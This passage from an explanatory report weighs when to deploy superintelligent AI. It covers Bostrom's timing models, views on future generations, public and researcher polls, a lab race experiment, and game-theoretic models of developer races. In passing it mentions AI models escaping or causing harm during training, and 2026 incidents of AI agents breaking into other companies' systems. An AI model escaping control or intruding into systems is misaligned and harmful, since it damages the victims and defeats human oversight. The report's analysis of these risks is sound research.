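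The 80-year-old's hurdle is 5 × 0.8 − 0.07, or 3.9 points. Two points are not enough, so if she thinks only of her own lifespan, she should want to launch now. The 20-year-old already has the death rate that a successful launch would give her, so she loses almost nothing by waiting a year. Her hurdle is slightly below zero, so she should wait even if the year brought no safety gain. With steady safety progress, she might reasonably wait for decades, until she is old enough for her own death rate to matter.

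Health and income have similar effects. A 30-year-old with a fatal disease is in much the same position as the 80-year-old. People who are poor or in pain lose less if the launch fails and gain more if it succeeds. The 20-year-old's hurdle would rise to about 0.9 points if she expected life after AI to be twice as good and discounted the future by 3 percent a year.

Love for other people narrows the gap between old and young. Suppose the 80-year-old cares about the 20-year-old, her granddaughter, as much as about herself. Averaging their two death rates lowers her hurdle from 3.9 points to about 2. But if the granddaughter cares equally about her grandmother, her own hurdle rises from zero to the same 2 points. Bostrom expects these effects to roughly cancel out across the population, since people love their parents as well as their children. A grandmother with five grandchildren would be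 willing to wait longer than the one in this example.

A society might also give extra weight to the worst off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch. The old and the sick have the least time left, and poor people also have less time left on average than rich people, even though poor countries have younger populations.

This depends on who counts as badly off. Bostrom describes a "full cup" view, in which a person who has lived to about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more years. The young then have the strongest claim, because they could lose their normal lifespan in a failed launch, and the best delay becomes much longer. Bostrom rejects this view because old age would no longer mean illness and decline if the medicine worked. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds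 would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

The age of the people who control the decision also matters. If they are always healthy and middle-aged, each new group may have good personal reasons to wait, and the launch may never happen. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this unless a single developer or an international body controlled the timing.

### Pausing at the last moment

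A year of safety work may achieve more at some stages than at others. Bostrom divides the time before launch into the period before anyone can build the full system and the period between building it and deploying it widely. Until the system exists, researchers have to study weaker ones and guess which findings will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use its abilities to speed up their work. He assumes a few weeks or months of very fast progress, about a year of fast progress, and then a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

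Suppose the system is ready and the risk is 20 percent. Safety work first cuts the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year, which brings it to about 13 percent after four months. The rate then falls to 25 percent a year, and another year brings the risk to 10 percent. If progress then slows to 5 percent a year, the next year would lower the risk by only half a point, less than the 2.2 points needed to justify waiting. The best pause is therefore about 16 months.

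Bostrom finds that pauses of months or a few years are best in a wide range of cases. In some of them, he also favors faster development beforehand, to reach the stage where a pause is productive sooner. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then be prepared to slow down before full deployment.

Testing the system during the pause would make the pause more useful. In his model, researchers start out thinking the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 percent. They run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system's chance of failing equals its current risk. By the first test, their average estimate of the risk is 40 percent. A pass lowers it to about 24 percent and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. Researchers can then launch early if the system keeps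 passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, which works better than fixing a date in advance.

This advice assumes that the danger begins at deployment. If a model can escape or cause harm during training or testing, developing the capability quickly brings forward the hazard that the pause is meant to reduce. Bostrom's calculation has no equivalent of Gan's step hazard, which comes from training a stronger model.

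The pause also has to be feasible. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead for safety work, because this needs no regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates that any current lead is only a few months, so a 16-month pause would require other developers to stop too. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, development might move to secret or military projects, or a temporary ban might become permanent. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, progress could also be dangerously sudden once it ends.

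### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he took an impersonal view. He argued that lowering extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

If humanity has a billion good years ahead of it, ten million years is 1 percent of its future, so losing that much time is about as bad as a 1 percent chance of losing everything. The reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a one-year delay is then less than a ten-millionth of a percentage point, compared with 1.9 points on the person-affecting view.

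The answers differ so much because the two views imply different losses when someone dies during the wait. On the person-affecting view, she loses everything the launch could have given her, and nothing makes up for that loss. If 2.5 percent of people die in a year, a year's delay loses 2.5 percent of the total benefit. On the impersonal view, her death is still bad, but other people will be born and live through the good centuries she misses, whereas extinction would prevent all of those lives.

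The impersonal answer requires almost no pure time preference. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a billion equally good years are worth only about as much as 33 undiscounted years. The impersonal answer also assumes that humanity is safe while it waits. *a simple model of agi deployment risk* includes other dangers and finds that an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole.

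Suppose those other dangers carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, a successful launch would end them, and the AI risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Someone who wants only to maximize humanity's chance of survival should then wait about 29 years, until the AI risk is just under 1 percent. In Bostrom's model for existing people, the wait was eight months.

Most people probably hold neither view in its pure form. If the people in his model would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for later generations, they could wait almost eleven years in the same example, and the risk at launch would be about 6 percent instead of 19. A modest concern for the future therefore makes a large difference, at least when safety work progresses steadily.

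### Descendants and the fear of extinction

A parent may accept dying before a benefit arrives if her children will live to enjoy it. *The Paradox of Doom*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, uses this idea to distinguish impatience due to the risk of one's own death from impatience due to the risk of human extinction.

Suppose that each year a person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying from ordinary causes and humanity has a 0.5 percent chance of going extinct. If she cares only about herself, the two are equally bad, so she discounts the future at about 3 percent a year. If she cares equally about all members of a family that stays the same size, her discount rate falls to 0.5 percent. A descendant will take her place if she dies of ordinary causes, but extinction would kill her descendants too.

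If the extinction risk rises to 1 percent, both rates go up by half a point. The selfish person's rate rises from 3 to 3.5 percent, while the rate of the person who cares about her family doubles from 0.5 to 1 percent. The paradox in the title, that a greater danger of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it, therefore applies even to people who care about their descendants. Growiec and Prettner also consider an evolutionary version in which a child carries only half of a parent's genes. Births then make up for only part of the loss when someone dies, so the risk of individual death still makes people somewhat impatient.

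In the timing rule, concern for descendants has the same effect as a lower death rate before launch. The more a person sees her descendants' lives as a substitute for her own, the less she loses if she dies during the delay, which lowers her hurdle.

The paradox is weaker for a delay that people expect to work. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the extinction risk, such as pausing the development of dangerous AI capabilities. Someone who thinks a slowdown would succeed sees a better chance of surviving and so has more reason to be patient.

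### Whose operation is it?

Unlike a heart patient choosing surgery, whoever launches a superintelligence decides for everyone. A hospital may not operate on an unwilling patient, even if the operation would raise average life expectancy on the ward. Yet a society that applied the timing rule to its average member could launch to benefit 80-year-olds while exposing 20-year-olds to a risk they have good reason to refuse.

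Delay doesn't have everyone's consent either, since patients who expect to die during it might object. Launching and delaying still differ if, as many people believe, exposing someone to a new danger is worse than withholding a possible rescue. A calculation of average lifespans ignores this distinction. Bostrom notes that his catastrophe probability could also represent the share of the population that a launch would kill. In the launch-or-never model, as in Jones's, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is therefore no worse than the certain death of 97 percent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would agree to that certain loss. Bostrom has replied that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the simple model ignores how unequal the result would be.

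Another problem is that Bostrom's models give everyone the longer life. If only a tenth of people received the treatment and everyone else lived another 40 years, average remaining life expectancy would still rise enough to give a break-even risk of 77 percent, even though nine people in ten would face the danger of the launch and gain no extra years. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the leading country and the developers themselves might gain more than others, but he doesn't address this in the paper. His models also treat death as the worst outcome, while some people might consider it worse to live under a hostile AI after a failed launch, or at the mercy of whoever controlled the AI after a successful one.

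The models also assume that superintelligence, and nothing else, will deliver the medicine. Bostrom notes that if people became confident that other research would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year delay would carry less risk of death than ten years of waiting does now. He doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is, but even a moderate chance of it would make waiting more attractive, especially to the young.

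Many people want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as the continuation of humanity or a life in a world they still understand. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he has more to lose from a delay than most people, yet he still objects to acceleration, which suggests that age alone is a poor guide to what a person would choose.

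Bostrom accepts that people's stated preferences may not follow their narrow self-interest, because they may care about grandchildren or future generations, or disagree about how dangerous AI is. He presents the person-affecting view as one way to look at the problem, and says his results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

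## What do people choose when they are surveyed or put in an experimental race?

Americans generally tell pollsters that they would like AI to develop more slowly, but pollsters rarely specify how long the delay would last or how much risk it would remove. In September 2026, Ipsos surveyed 1,277 American adults online for Reuters. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55 percent said slowing AI down would be a good thing and 13 percent said it would be a bad thing. When asked what mattered more for the country, 73 percent chose developing AI safely and responsibly, and 23 percent chose staying ahead of the rest of the world.

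Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 American adults for Politico in the same month. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48 percent wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31 percent wanted it to continue and 22 percent didn't know. Sixty-three percent thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, including 17 percent who thought it almost certainly would. At least 15 percent therefore saw a moderate risk or worse but didn't choose a pause. Some of them may doubt that a pause would work, and others may think the benefits are worth the risk.

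Some polls do mention a downside to slower development. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that in that year's Axios Harris 100 poll, 77 percent of Americans wanted companies to take their time and avoid errors, even if breakthroughs came later, while 23 percent preferred speed, even if it meant some mistakes. The result was similar across generations. Bostrom's timing rule predicts that the generations would differ if people thought only of their own lifespans, because an 80-year-old has much more to lose from a delay than a 20-year-old. Perhaps older people were thinking of their grandchildren, or few respondents pictured a "breakthrough" as the medicine that would save them.

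*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports on a nationally representative survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on American competitiveness in technology. In the survey, 80 percent of adults want the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9 percent want the fastest possible development even if that means fewer rules. The question combines safety with data security, so someone who worries only about her medical records would be among the 80 percent.

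### What AI researchers prefer

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked them to pick the rate of global progress over the next five years that "would make you feel most optimistic for humanity's future". The instructions added, "Assume any change in speed affects all projects equally." This removes rivalry, so the question is closer to the choice that matters here.

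AI Impacts published the newest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but it uses answers from December 2024. The table compares the two rounds and takes its 2024 figures from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The risk estimates cover "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to this report's definition of a catastrophe.

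| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer slower progress | 35% | 34% |
| Prefer much slower progress (included above) | 5% | 9% |
| Prefer the current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Prefer faster progress | 38% | 34% |
| Median estimate of the risk | 5% | 10% |
| Average estimate of the risk | 16% | 18% |

Even with rivalry set aside, only about a third of these researchers wanted slower progress, and just as many wanted it faster. The median risk estimate doubled in a year, while the share who wanted to slow down stayed the same. These results may be consistent, since a researcher who puts the risk at 10 percent and thinks another year wouldn't change it has no safety reason to wait.

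The survey may not represent the people who decide how fast the labs go. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and got 2,052 replies (10 percent). It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Staff at frontier labs are probably under-represented, because those labs now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to compile its list. The answers also predate the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems.

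Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers more recently, in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40 percent of them wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to either slow or stop it. Almost half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. Because the sample was small and the question was different, the survey can't show whether opinion has changed since 2024.

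### Why these answers don't give a price

To find someone's hurdle, a researcher would have to vary the delay and the risk together. For example, she could ask people to choose between advanced AI in 2035 with a 10 percent probability of catastrophe and the same AI in 2037 with an 8 percent probability. Someone who finds the two equally good has a hurdle of about 1 percentage point a year. For people who prefer one or the other, she could change the dates and probabilities until she finds their hurdles. Economists call this a choice experiment and use it to price things that nobody sells, such as cleaner air.

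There appears to be no published choice experiment of this kind for AI, so nobody can compare people's hurdles with those in the models. The comparison would be useful because the models give different hurdles. At a starting risk of 10 percent, Jones's second model implies a hurdle of about 0.5 percentage points for a year's delay if AI brings both growth and longer lives. Bostrom's rule gives 2.2 points, or about 0.65 using the actual death rate.

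*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates willingness to pay from a theoretical model rather than a survey. In the model, a planner acting for society would give up 70 percent or more of yearly consumption to remove an immediate 10 percent risk of extinction. That figure depends on assumptions about how people value consumption and survival, and it measures the sacrifice in money rather than months of delay.

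The polls can't show how much a delay must lower extinction risk before people will support it, because their answers also depend on how much they expect it to lower the risk. Suppose one person requires a reduction of at least 0.1 percentage points to support a year's delay, and another requires at least 0.5. If the first expected the delay to lower the risk from 10 to 9.8 percent and the second expected it to lower the risk from 10 to 5 percent, both would tell a pollster they support it.

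Asking people for the missing numbers might not help much, because even experts have trouble estimating probabilities like these. The median in the AI Impacts survey doubled, while the average rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 when a fairly small group changes its mind. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a slightly modified version of the question at a Harvard event, where the audience's median answer beforehand was around 50 percent. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger, so a higher number is unsurprising. But a hurdle is a difference between two such estimates, often of less than a point, and probably few people could say whether they would wait a year for a 0.5-point reduction in risk but not for 0.3.

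Wording also affects the answers specialists give. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. Likewise, in another study of more than 4,000 people, only 3 percent of researchers named existential risk as their main concern when they could name any concern, according to Portfolio.

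Members of the public also answer differently when the question changes. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* compares two 2023 results. In the AIMS survey, 49 percent of respondents thought AI development was too fast, and 30 percent thought the pace was fine. In a poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, 72 percent preferred slowing down. In a 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, a political group, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19 to 33 percent after respondents considered the threat of China leading the world in AI, though half still preferred limits.

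Finally, respondents' answers to a poll don't change how long they wait for a cancer drug or how much risk they face. The poll is therefore poor evidence of whether the 77 percent who said they would accept delayed breakthroughs would still accept a ten-year delay in a treatment for their own illness.

### Racing for a two-pound prize

An experiment can give people something to lose. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to play rival companies developing a technology. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 people, with an average age of 28.5. Half were women, 44 percent were South African and 11 percent were Polish.

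Each participant first chose one of six coin flips. The safest paid 28 points whichever side came up, and the riskiest paid either 2 or 70. The riskier options mostly paid more on average, so the choice measured how much average payoff a person would give up for certainty. A hundred points were worth £2, and participants also received a fixed £2 for taking part.

The participants then played the race in pairs. Each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each player earned 1 point that round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it would last nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each.

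Each Unsafe choice also raised the winner's risk of a setback, in which she would lose everything she had earned in the race. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a setback, depending on the treatment, and one who had chosen it in half the rounds had half that chance. The same rule applied to players who tied for first place, but losers faced no risk of a setback.

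The table shows the average number of points a player earns in a nine-round game if both players stick to one choice. The figures follow from Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 60 or 90 percent, both players do best if they both always choose Safe. But a player whose rival always chooses Unsafe earns more by always choosing Unsafe too than by always choosing Safe, even at 90 percent. At 90 percent, she can do even better by choosing Safe once and Unsafe after that. She then finishes half a step behind, loses the race, and keeps about 17 points without any risk.

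### What moved the players

Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more cautious at 90 percent than at 60. They found practically no difference, with an effect size of 0.03 standard deviations.

They added the 10 percent treatment later. The gap between it and each of the others is about a third of a standard deviation, which is small to moderate and only just statistically significant. (A caption in the paper reverses the direction, but the averages are clear.) This gap may not be due to the risk, because the treatments ran one after another over more than a year, and 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent treatment were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent treatment. Once the analysis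 accounts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between treatments are no longer significant.

The players' caution did not predict their choices either. People who had picked riskier coin flips were slightly less likely to choose Unsafe, but the effect is too small to distinguish from zero. Even at the upper end of the margin of error, moving from the safest coin flip to the riskiest would raise the odds of an Unsafe choice by only about a quarter. But a single coin-flip choice with pennies at stake is a crude measure of caution, and a better measure might reveal a stronger link.

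Attitude to risk does predict what people say about AI. In *Support for AI Development* (2024), respondents who rated themselves more willing to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10, agreed more strongly that AI should be developed further. But these respondents had no opponent, whereas in the race even a cautious player had reason to choose Unsafe if she expected her rival to do so.

Players seemed to respond to each other. Those who had just chosen Safe had 80 to 90 percent higher odds of choosing Unsafe next if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 percent. But some of this difference may exist because certain pairs were more reckless from the start. The analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance accounts for this by giving each pair its own general tendency to choose Unsafe. In that analysis, the chance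 rises from 50 to about 57 percent, and the effect narrowly misses statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind made people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect is barely significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis accounts for the player's first move, and not significant (p = 0.113) when it doesn't. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and her opponent Safe, a larger lead was estimated to raise those odds. In a simpler analysis that averages over these situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

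Fernández Domingos and Han say that they looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and that the patterns don't establish cause and effect. They also built a simulation in which players copy successful strategies. When success strongly influences copying, the simulated players almost never choose Unsafe at a maximum risk of 90 percent, unlike the real players. The simulation fits the data better with a lot of random behaviour added, so it explains little about why people chose as they did.

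### From players to companies

In a laboratory game, the experimenters set the payoffs, so they know which outcome is better for the players. At a maximum risk of 60 or 90 percent, a pair that always chose Safe would have earned more than twice as much as a pair that always chose Unsafe. Players still chose Unsafe more than half the time, and ended up worse off than they could have been together. The same could be true of frontier labs, though the game can't establish this.

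The risk in the game also differs from the risk of a catastrophe. Only the winner bears it, so a player can escape it by losing, whereas a lab that falls behind could still be wiped out by a rival's AI. Companies could be more reckless than the players because a leading lab would bear only part of the harm it caused. But the players stood to lose only a pound or two, while the head of a lab could lose her life and everyone she knows, which might make her more careful.

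Unlike the players, labs can also negotiate, inspect each other's work and build a reputation over years. The players were anonymous, couldn't talk, and met for a single game in a session of about 20 minutes. Decisions at a lab pass through boards, investors and lawyers, and no single person's attitude to risk determines them.

The game can't provide a hurdle because no choice delayed the players' money, which they all received at the end of the session. It also doesn't isolate the effect of competition, since every player had a rival and Unsafe also paid more in each round. Some people might have chosen Unsafe just as often without a rival. To find out, experimenters could run the same game with a single player, and then a version in which the two players vote on a speed that binds them both.

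## Why would companies that prefer a slower race keep racing?

The players in the laboratory race often chose Unsafe even when both would have earned more by staying safe. Some may have misjudged the game, but economists have built models in which companies make the same choice without making a mistake. That choice depends largely on how far a company gets ahead by racing when its rival doesn't, and on how much danger its own racing adds.

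### Two labs and one prize

In an invented example, two equal labs compete for a prize worth 100, and each can go slowly or race. The probability of catastrophe is 5 percent if both go slowly, 15 percent if one races and 25 percent if both race. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing. Labs that move at the same speed are equally likely to win, so each can expect 47.5 (0.95 × 50) if both go slowly and 37.5 (0.75 × 50) if both race.

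The table shows what one lab can expect, depending on how often a lone racer beats a slow rival.

| Lone racer's chance of winning | Both slow | Racing against a slow rival | Slow against a racing rival | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47.5 | 68 | 17 | 37.5 |
| 55% | 47.5 | 46.75 | 38.25 | 37.5 |

If a lab that races alone wins 80 percent of the time, each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 68 instead of 47.5 if its rival goes slowly, and 37.5 instead of 17 if its rival races. Both labs therefore race and get 37.5, although both would prefer the 47.5 they would get if both went slowly. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If a lab that races alone wins only 55 percent of the time, each lab does better by going slowly, whatever the other does, so both go slowly without any agreement. Racing becomes the better choice when a lone racer's chance of winning passes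 about 56 percent.

The labs in both rows of the table have the same attitude to risk, value the prize equally, and agree on every probability of catastrophe. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the first pair's racing that they care less about safety.

A stronger fear of catastrophe may not be enough to stop the race. Suppose each lab counts a catastrophe as a loss of 160, on top of missing the prize, and a lone racer again wins 80 percent of the time. Two slow labs can now expect 39.5 each, and two racing labs can expect −2.5 each, which is worse than if nobody had built the technology. But both still race, because each lab does better by racing whatever its rival does. Against a slow rival, it can expect 44 by racing and 39.5 by going slowly. Against a racing rival, it can expect −2.5 by racing and −7 by going slowly. The labs slow down only if the loss exceeds 205. Below that level,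 a lab gains more from its better chance of winning than it loses from the 10 percentage points of risk that racing adds.

Sharing the prize would also remove the incentive to race, because finishing first would matter less. Even at the original payoffs, giving the loser a little over 40 percent of it would be enough.

### Cutting safety to stay ahead

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman first formalized the problem in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if the team wins. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

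The teams' choices depend partly on their enmity, or how much they mind a rival's success. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster, while a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same idea to companies, which may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster if coming first isn't worth much or if the disaster would wreck the economy they depend on.

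Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.2, and would rather have a 20 percent chance of succeeding than let a rival win. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.3, where the runner-up could win only by taking no precautions. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity were 0.5, the same leader could choose 0.6.

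Adding teams shrinks the leader's average lead. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five cuts the average lead from one third to one sixth and raises the probability of disaster from 67 to 83 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers the probability of disaster from 67 to 42 percent. The scale is arbitrary, so these percentages show only the direction of the effects.

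Knowing more about each other makes the teams less safe. If two teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50 percent instead of 67 percent. A team that cuts safety without knowing where it stands is certain to lower its chance of success, and may gain nothing if it was already far ahead or far behind. When everyone can see that the race is close, a small cut could decide it, so the leader has to make one first.

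### Does each extra lab add danger?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. In the model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms together put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and the risk of doom rises.

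When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. They do so because a firm that quits is still exposed to the catastrophe its rivals might cause, and it gives up its own chance at the prize. In an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The labs in the worked example were in the same position when they raced despite an expected value of −2.5.

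The critical number of firms also matters for policies that ration chips. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on how many firms there are. Below the critical number, firms expect to gain from success, and according to Dziuda they may use extra resources to make their systems safer as well as more capable, so limiting computing power could do harm. Above it, extra resources make disaster more likely.

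Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can slow its rivals by credibly committing to go slowly. To see how this might work, suppose each lab's chance of coming first equals its share of the total speed. A lab at speed 10, facing a rival at speed 10, improves its chance by 2.4 percentage points if it speeds up to 11. If the rival has slowed to 5, the same increase adds only 2.1 points, so the lab has less to gain from speed. The lab would also come first two times in three instead of one in two, so more of the danger depends on its own care and it has more to gain from safety.

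A commitment to go slowly works only if the rival believes it and can slow down by degrees. In the worked example, labs can only race or go slowly, and a lone racer wins 80 percent of the time, so a lab that committed to going slowly would end up with a payoff of 17.

A cautious, government-backed competitor could reduce the pressure to race in the same way, since private firms would face a rival that puts safety first. But it would also add one more competitor, so the benefit depends on how cautious it is.

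Polborn, one of the three economists, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a contest in which the danger is greatest with two competitors, and adding more makes everyone more careful. Each competitor chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the contest, but if they are looser than some unknown threshold, the technology destroys everyone. Whether that happens depends only on the competitor with the loosest restrictions.

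Suppose a player's chance of winning is its share of the total strength. With two equal players, one that makes itself 10 percent stronger raises its chance of winning from 50 to 52.4 percent. With ten, the same step adds the same chance of death but raises the chance of winning only from 10 to 10.9 percent. By contrast, in the model with a fixed pool of resources, splitting the pool among more firms pushes them to go faster. So whether breaking up a large lab would make the race more dangerous depends on details that nobody has measured.

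In Polborn's model, every player ends up with the same restrictions, even if some fear the catastrophe far more than others. A player that is more careful than the most reckless one lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. The level of danger the group can settle at depends only on the player that values winning most relative to survival. If strength almost completely determines who wins, all players drop all restrictions, however little they value the prize. So one lab that is eager to win could keep several others racing faster than they would like.

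The result is so stark because one player's caution doesn't reduce the danger at all if another player is more reckless. If each lab adds its own share of the risk, as in the worked example, a careful lab reduces the danger somewhat even when its rivals race.

### When the size of the catastrophe stops mattering

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes this further. In Tan's model, the size of the catastrophe has no effect at all on when rivals deploy AGI. Two developers each have to decide whether to deploy first. The first pays a cost I. With probability π the system works and the winner gets its value V. Otherwise, everyone suffers a loss D. If the winner takes everything, the two developers expect:

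Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Coming second: −(1 − π)D

A developer prefers to go first if the top line is larger than the bottom one. The term (1 − π)D appears in both, so it cancels, and the condition becomes πV > I. This condition doesn't depend on how bad the catastrophe is.

Suppose the system has an 80 percent chance of working, costs 10 to deploy and would be worth 25, and each developer would lose 100 in a catastrophe. Going first is worth 20 − 20 − 10, or −10. Coming second is worth −20. Going first is better by 10, even though both results are losses. If each developer would lose 1,000 instead, going first is worth −190 and coming second −200, so the difference is still 10.

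If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, a developer wants to go first when the system is worth more than 12.5, but the payoff from going first is positive only when the system is worth more than 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the loss is 1,000, the region runs from 12.5 to 262.5, because developers still want to go first above 12.5 but the system must be worth far more for them to come out ahead.

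This result depends on the assumption that waiting leaves the risk unchanged. A developer that holds back faces the same 20 percent chance of catastrophe, because its rival deploys an equally dangerous system at the same time. If holding back lowered the risk to 5 percent, coming second would be worth −5 in the example and going first −10, so waiting would be better. The size of the catastrophe would then also matter, because a larger loss would make waiting even more attractive.

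Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike can expect to survive, so the worse a war would be, the less willing the country is to start one. The same would hold for AI developers if each expected the other to wait. In the example, a system worth 25 brings an expected loss of 10 to whoever deploys it, while both developers get zero if neither deploys. A developer that trusted its rival to hold back would therefore hold back too, and deploying is the better choice only because the rival is about to deploy.

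A wartime case shows that rivals can take a shared danger seriously. Polborn recounts that some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than run that risk. He later decided that the work should stop if the chance of ignition was more than about three in a million, and calculations put it slightly lower. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, wrote that a similar fear contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue the bomb. If one side chose not to test a bomb, the danger would remain only if the other side tested one.

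Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the model describes a race already under way, in which a rival accelerates by default. Abraham, Kavner and Moon had earlier examined the choice developers face before a race begins. According to Tan, they found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. Both results could be right, for developers with different expectations about each other.

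A developer that thinks itself safer than its rival has an even stronger reason to hurry. Both developers may believe this, though at least one must be wrong. Suppose a developer believes its own system has an 80 percent chance of working but its rival's has only 70 percent. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, going first is still worth −10 but coming second is now worth −30, so the advantage of going first doubles from 10 to 20. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000, the advantage is 110. A developer therefore has more reason to race the more it fears a catastrophe, provided it trusts itself more than its rival.

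### Racing against a moving safety line

In the models so far, each lab chooses only once. Real labs watch each other for years and can change speed at any time, so a lab that slows down can start racing again if its rival doesn't follow. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, anywhere from a complete pause to full speed. The model also has a safety threshold, which is the level of capability that current safety methods and institutions can handle. The threshold rises at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' full speed.

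There is no danger as long as neither firm's capability exceeds the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, both firms face a shared risk of disaster, which may grow as that firm moves further past the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls, by a smaller amount, as its rival's capability rises. Pacing here means keeping capability level with the threshold.

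Some invented numbers show where the boundaries come from. Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit by 20 percent and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, and the safety threshold rises at half of full speed. (These are continuous growth rates, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold.) If both firms race, their profits grow by 20 − 10, or 10 percent a year. If both keep to half speed, their profits grow by 5 percent a year. Racing together therefore adds 5 points of growth a year, which is worth the risk only if the hazard is below 5 percent a year.

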